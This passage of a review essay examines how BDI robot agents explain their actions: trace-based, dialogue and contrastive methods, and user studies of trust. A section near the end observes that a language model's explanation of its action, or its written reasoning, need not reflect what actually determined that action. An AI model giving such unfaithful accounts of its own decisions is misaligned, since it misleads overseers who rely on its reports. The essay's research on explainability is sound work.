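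The team also added a sentence to every answer. Winikoff goes straight from an action to the reasons for selecting the plan, and leaves the programmer to understand that the action was part of that plan. The 2019 answers first say that "a plan was selected which contained" the action, then give the reasons. The extra sentence makes the answers longer and introduces the idea of a plan to people who may never have thought of a robot as having one. But without it, some answers would be puzzling. "I opened the hall door because the kitchen was empty" makes sense only to somebody who knows that opening the door was a step towards buying food.

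Koeman's team kept intentions apart and also covered plans triggered by a new belief instead of a goal, which Winikoff had left for later work. A household robot needs such plans because it should react to a smoke alarm even when it has no goal about smoke.

Winikoff's older method explains beliefs more fully than the 2019 rules do. It finds the step after which a condition began to follow from everything the agent believed, and it reports what else had to be true at that moment. Winikoff doesn't explain every step in between, as his own standard of completeness would require, because he thinks this would only clutter the answer. The 2019 rule looks for the moment when the agent set out to add the belief itself. That works for at(5,5), but an agent in Dennis's tutorials can also deduce things. For example, it deduces that a square is worth checking if there may be rubble there and it doesn't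 already believe that there is none. The agent never adds this conclusion as a belief, so when a user asks why it thinks a square is worth checking, there is no entry for the 2019 rules to find.

The two methods also differ in how they explain a perception. In Winikoff's simulation, a description of the environment lists the effects of each action, so an answer can connect a belief with the action that produced it. If the agent believes that it is in the second room, it can explain that it went there. The 2019 prototype would answer that it perceived this and give no further reason, even if the robot had just walked across the building to get there. The shorter answer omits a link that most people would take for granted, but it needs no model of what actions do. It may also be safer for a real robot, because the record shows only that the robot set off and later perceived a new position,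 and somebody could have carried it part of the way.

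## Do the answers help users, and do they justify trust?

Koeman's team did not test its explanations on users. The closest it came was a review by the developers of the oil-rig program, in which an agent guides an unmanned aircraft between the rig's legs, choosing a path according to the wind and the level of risk it can tolerate. After advising the team on the predicate dictionary, the developers looked at the explanations and confirmed that they would be useful to the intended users, who are experts in flying unmanned aircraft and inspecting offshore structures.

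This is weak evidence. The developers were speaking for other people and had helped with the wording. Fisher, Dennis and Webster had co-written papers on the same application. Expert operators also know far more about routes and targets than a household robot's owner would. Koeman and colleagues call the feedback informal. They planned to have the application's users evaluate the explanations, but it is unclear whether this happened. Most of the evidence about users comes from Winikoff and his collaborators, who have surveyed people about similar explanations from other BDI agents.

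### Why this rather than that?

The 2019 prototype can explain why a robot went to the shop, but not why it didn't order a delivery. In practice these are often the same question. If an owner who asks "Why did you go to the shop?" expected a delivery, the useful answer might be that the delivery service was closed. If the owner expected the robot to cook, the useful answer is that the kitchen was empty. Even when both answers are true, the better one depends on what the owner expected. Koeman and colleagues wanted to add such contrastive explanations because Tim Miller's review of social science research found that people mostly explain things by contrast with an alternative, which the person asking sometimes leaves unsaid.

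In *Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour Through Dialogue*, Dennis and Oren (2021) treat a puzzled question as a sign that the user's account of a run differs from the robot's. The robot has a trace of what happened, and the user has a trace of what they think should have happened. The user asks why the robot did or didn't do something at a certain time, and the two work backwards from there through plans, beliefs and perceptions, much as the 2019 rules do. At every point, either can accept a claim, ask about it or contradict it.

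In the main example, a Mars rover has stopped at a waypoint, and the user asks why it didn't drive on at step 17. The rover asks why it should have. The user names the plan for driving on, which requires the rover to be at the waypoint, to have the goal of reaching the final location and to believe that the terrain is safe. The user and the rover agree on the first two conditions. The user thinks the terrain has been safe since step 6, but the rover perceived at step 15 that it no longer was, and the dialogue ends there. In another example, the user expected a robot to inspect a wall instead of some storage barrels. The user and the robot agree on the facts, but the dialogue shows that they rank the two plans differently.

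Dennis and Oren prove that every such dialogue ends, essentially because each "why?" leads to an earlier step and there is a first step. They also prove that if the two accounts differ about an action, some dialogue will uncover an underlying difference in plans, priorities or perceptions. But these proofs assume a user who has a full set of plans in the robot's own language and applies them without mistakes. In the implementation, the "human" was a second program. A real owner has an expectation but probably couldn't name the plan behind it. Dennis and Oren leave it to later work to handle users who forget things or misapply rules.

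Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, needs only the alternative from the user. His method takes the full set of reasons for an action and removes those that don't help to explain why the agent passed over the alternative. His example is an agent that wants coffee. It can use a free machine in the kitchen, which requires a staff card, a better machine in Ann's office, or a shop. The agent fetches its own card and goes to the kitchen. A user who asks why it fetched its own card gets six reasons:

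- it wanted kitchen coffee;
- a staff card was available;
- its own card was available;
- Ann was not in her office;
- it preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee;
- it preferred its own card to a colleague's.

If the user asks why the robot fetched its own card instead of borrowing a colleague's, only the third and last reasons remain. The other four explain why it needed a card at all, and a colleague's card would have met that need too.

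When the user doesn't name an alternative, the software works out the answer for every valid one and combines them:

```
why(X) = why(X instead of F₁) ∪ why(X instead of F₂) ∪ …
```

X is the action, and each F is an action that could have started a different option at some point where the agent had a choice. The software therefore leaves out a reason only if it is irrelevant to all the alternatives. Winikoff tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated programs, naming the alternative each time. Once the full explanation contained more than about ten reasons, the typical contrastive explanation stopped growing, even as the full one got longer.

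This method works on a general diagram of the agent's goals and options, which does not distinguish the robot's first trip to the kitchen from its fifth. *AgentSpeaX* (Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a record of the run and attaches a time to every reason. Its test case is a cleaning robot that finds no rubbish at time 1 and some at time 2. When a user asks why the robot picked up the rubbish, the software lists both beliefs with their times, the goals involved, and the fact that the plan for moving on no longer applied. The 2019 rules omit this last kind of reason, which could let the robot that ordered a delivery explain that it had no food to cook.

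When the guards of two plans both hold, an AgentSpeaX explanation can also include the agent's preference for one of them. In Jason, the BDI language the team used, the agent takes the first usable plan in the program, so preferences appear only if somebody supplies them separately. The team translated the test run into the explainer's format by hand and has not yet fully dealt with plans triggered by new beliefs, which the 2019 prototype covers. It also did not test the explanations on users.

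### What people want to hear

Preferences seem to be worth including in explanations. *Why Bad Coffee?*, by Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, describes two surveys in which people ranked five explanations of the same behaviour. In the first, 109 people recruited online read about an agent getting coffee. They ranked explanations that gave a specific preference, for example that the chosen coffee was better than the kitchen's and cheaper than the shop's, above those that gave only beliefs, or only a goal and beliefs.

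In the second survey, a phone assistant buys a bus ticket for somebody who usually walks or cycles home, and the surprised user presses a "please explain" button. Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023) report in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour* that including a preference multiplied the odds that people would favour an explanation by about 11, while including beliefs multiplied them by 2.3 and including a goal by 1.7. The favourite of the five explanations combined beliefs and preferences, and was neither the shortest nor the longest.

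The 2019 prototype's standard answer gives a goal and the beliefs that made a plan usable, and explanations of this type did poorly in both surveys. However, the respondents were choosing between explanations side by side, and an owner given only one might be quite satisfied with it. Neither survey tested whether people understood the agent better afterwards.

Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, asked when people want an explanation as well as what it should contain. They gave 33 students and academics short descriptions of a kitchen robot doing something unexpected. In one, the user asks it to put some cups in the dishwasher, and it goes to the dishwasher first, because it can't open the door while holding things. For each point by which surprise rose on a five-point scale, the odds that a participant wanted an explanation more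 than tripled (an odds ratio of 3.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.93 to 5.62). The 120 responses came from only 33 people, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. Participants also rated six types of explanation:

| What the explanation contained | Average usefulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| The circumstances that determined the action | 4.38 |
| The same, plus an unnecessary further action | 4.06 |
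| Many of the robot's current beliefs | 3.88 |
| Many of its current intentions | 3.34 |
| Its high-level goal | 1.59 |
| A specific action | 1.53 |

The low score for goals makes sense, since a user who has just told the robot to load the dishwasher already knows its goal. A robot that acts on its own initiative might have more reason to state its goal. For a button like Koeman's, the table suggests that the guard matters most and that programmers should write the deciding circumstances into it.

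Wang and colleagues also propose that the robot explain an action without waiting for the button press when the action is likely to surprise the user. The robot keeps a list of the actions that a user would expect to follow each other. If its next action isn't on the list, it explains the action and adds it to the list, so that it doesn't explain the same thing twice. Different users can have different lists. The method assumes that after one explanation, a user will expect the action from then on.

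### Whether an explanation is better than none

None of these studies compared giving explanations with giving none. Winikoff made that comparison in a 2026 online survey with 161 responses. He excluded 57 participants who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust, which left 104, or about 35 in each of three groups. Everyone read six short scenarios, three about a robot making pancakes and three about a search-and-rescue drone. One group received full explanations, another received contrastive explanations, and the third received none.

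Contrastive explanations led to more trust than full ones. With contrastive explanations, median trust on a five-point scale was 3.5 for the pancake robot and 3.67 for the drone. With full explanations, the medians were 3.0 and 3.17, although the paper is inconsistent about which belongs to which machine. The evidence was fairly strong for the pancake robot (p = 0.009) but marginal for the drone (p = 0.042), especially because Winikoff ran many tests. People who received contrastive explanations also reported understanding the robot better, but this was a self-rating, and the difference appeared in only one of six scenarios.

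The group without explanations reported median trust of 3.33 and 3.5, and neither kind of explanation made a statistically significant difference. When asked whether the machine had done what it should, people given full explanations rated it lower than people given none in two scenarios. In one, the robot flips a pancake with a spatula, and in the other, a drone with a low battery heads for a charging station. The full explanations therefore made people doubt machines that were behaving correctly.

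Winikoff suspects that the full explanations were too long or complicated. One reason given for taking ingredients out of a cupboard was that the robot had not collected them. In two of the drone scenarios, the cause may be simpler. The full explanation mentions guiding a rescuer, although the drone is delivering supplies. A reader who noticed this had good reason to trust the drone less.

People's preferences also did not reliably predict which explanation gave them more confidence. When Winikoff showed participants both versions, they preferred the full explanation in the same two scenarios in which it had lowered confidence. In those scenarios, the contrastive versions left out relevant reasons. The robot's explanation for flipping the pancake was that it had a spatula, because the software was comparing flipping with tossing the pancake in the air. Most people were probably wondering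 why it was time to flip the pancake, but the explanation omitted that the first side was done. The drone's contrastive explanation similarly omitted its low battery. A contrastive explanation that uses the wrong alternative can be worse than a full one, so Winikoff suggests letting users specify the alternative.

His results fit some earlier ones. He cites a study of a health app for children with diabetes in which explanations made participants less likely to follow the app's recommendations. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also notes that robots' explanations may fail to improve people's understanding or decisions. There is not yet good reason to assume that a button would make owners trust their robots more.

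### True reasons and false beliefs

Fisher could accept all this, because he argues that explicit reasons give people better evidence about what a robot is trying to do, and evidence can be good even if it doesn't make anybody feel more confident. The limits of that evidence are a harder problem for him, because a correctly built trace shows why the agent made its choice but not that its beliefs were true.

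Winikoff (2024) illustrates this with an invented accident in *Towards Engineering Explainable Autonomous Systems*. A self-driving car has hit a pedestrian, and an investigator asks it why it didn't stop. It answers that another car was close behind and that it couldn't perform another manoeuvre. The investigator asks about the second reason and eventually learns that the car prioritised avoiding the vehicles around it. Its image-processing module had not recognised the pedestrian as a human because packages the person was carrying hid too much of their body.

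The car in this example hit a pedestrian even though its planning software rightly puts pedestrians first. Inspecting only the software's goals would reveal no problem, and formal verification might prove that it never knowingly chooses to hit a person. Neither the 2019 prototype nor Dennis and Oren's dialogue could have explained the mistake, because their explanations go back no further than what the agent perceived.

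Even so, the answers narrow the search. They show that the goals and priorities were sound and that the decision followed from a false belief, so the investigator can next examine the software that produced the belief. With a system that offers no reasons, the investigator would have to consider bad priorities, faulty planning and faulty vision. Winikoff cites a study of automated driving that gives this some support. Compared with ordinary "why" explanations, contrastive explanations did not improve participants' understanding, but did make them significantly better at deciding who was accountable for a collision or near miss.

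Winikoff proposes giving every component its own recorder and explainer, behind a single user interface, so that users can trace the false belief to its cause. A question about the agent's choice would go to its trace, while a question about the pedestrian would go to the vision module's explainer, which might highlight the parts of the image that influenced the result or rerun the module on altered images. This design would suit Fisher's hybrid architecture, but it is only a proposal. Winikoff lists several unsolved problems, including how to route a question when several components shared a decision and how to make the recorders tamper-proof.

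A belief that the robot reveals is also useful only to someone who can check it. The owner who sees soup in the fridge will spot the robot's mistake. A passenger who hears that the road ahead is clear may have no time to look, and a confident explanation might even discourage them from looking. More trust is therefore not good in itself. Suppose explanations persuade owners to accept 95% of a robot's decisions instead of 80%. The explanations have helped if all the additional decisions are good, but owners may be worse off than before if they also accept more of the robot's mistakes.

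To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to include a robot that is sometimes wrong and see whether explanations help people rely on it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Winikoff's 2026 survey could not test this because both machines behaved properly throughout, and the surveys of preferences and usefulness did not try to. None of these surveys undermines Fisher's claim about evidence, but they don't show that ordinary users can make good use of that evidence.

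### Robots run by learned models

All these methods rely on a program whose beliefs, goals and plans a person can read. Robots can now work without such a program. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test of leading language models controlling a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised every task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and was then tested with new rooms, lighting and task details.

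The notes and code are useful. An engineer could read the code to find the condition that made the robot close its hand, much as they could use a trace to find a guard. But the notes and code don't show the beliefs and plans behind each decision, or why the model wrote that condition rather than another.

A language model can also give a fluent answer to "Why did you do that?" without any trace, and can even describe beliefs and goals. But it generates this answer as new text after the action. The answer may match what determined the action, but nothing in the design guarantees that it does. Reasoning that a model writes down before acting has a similar weakness, because the computation that selects the action need not follow the written steps. A Gwendolen agent, by contrast, acts on the plan that appears in its trace.

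Researchers could instead infer reasons from behaviour. Winikoff mentions work that builds a model of an agent from its observed actions and ascribes beliefs and intentions to it. This might extend his explanations to agents that weren't programmed with beliefs and intentions. The inferred reasons would help users predict a robot, but they would be an outsider's interpretation, like the reasons people attribute to each other.

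A hybrid would keep part of the original guarantee. Learned models could recognise objects, control movement and suggest plans, while a BDI agent decided what to do. Winikoff and colleagues warn that plans generated by language models may make decisions harder to trace because they lack a stable symbolic structure. The agent would therefore have to receive each suggestion as an explicit plan, with a guard it could check and record.

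Suppose a household robot of this kind has a vision model that identifies food and a language model that suggests meals. It serves soup, and its owner asks why it didn't make an omelette. If the language model had suggested both dishes, the robot's agent could explain that it believed there were no eggs, or that it preferred the quicker meal. If there were eggs in the fridge, the agent could not explain why the vision model had missed them. If the language model had never suggested an omelette, the agent could say only that it had no plan to make one.
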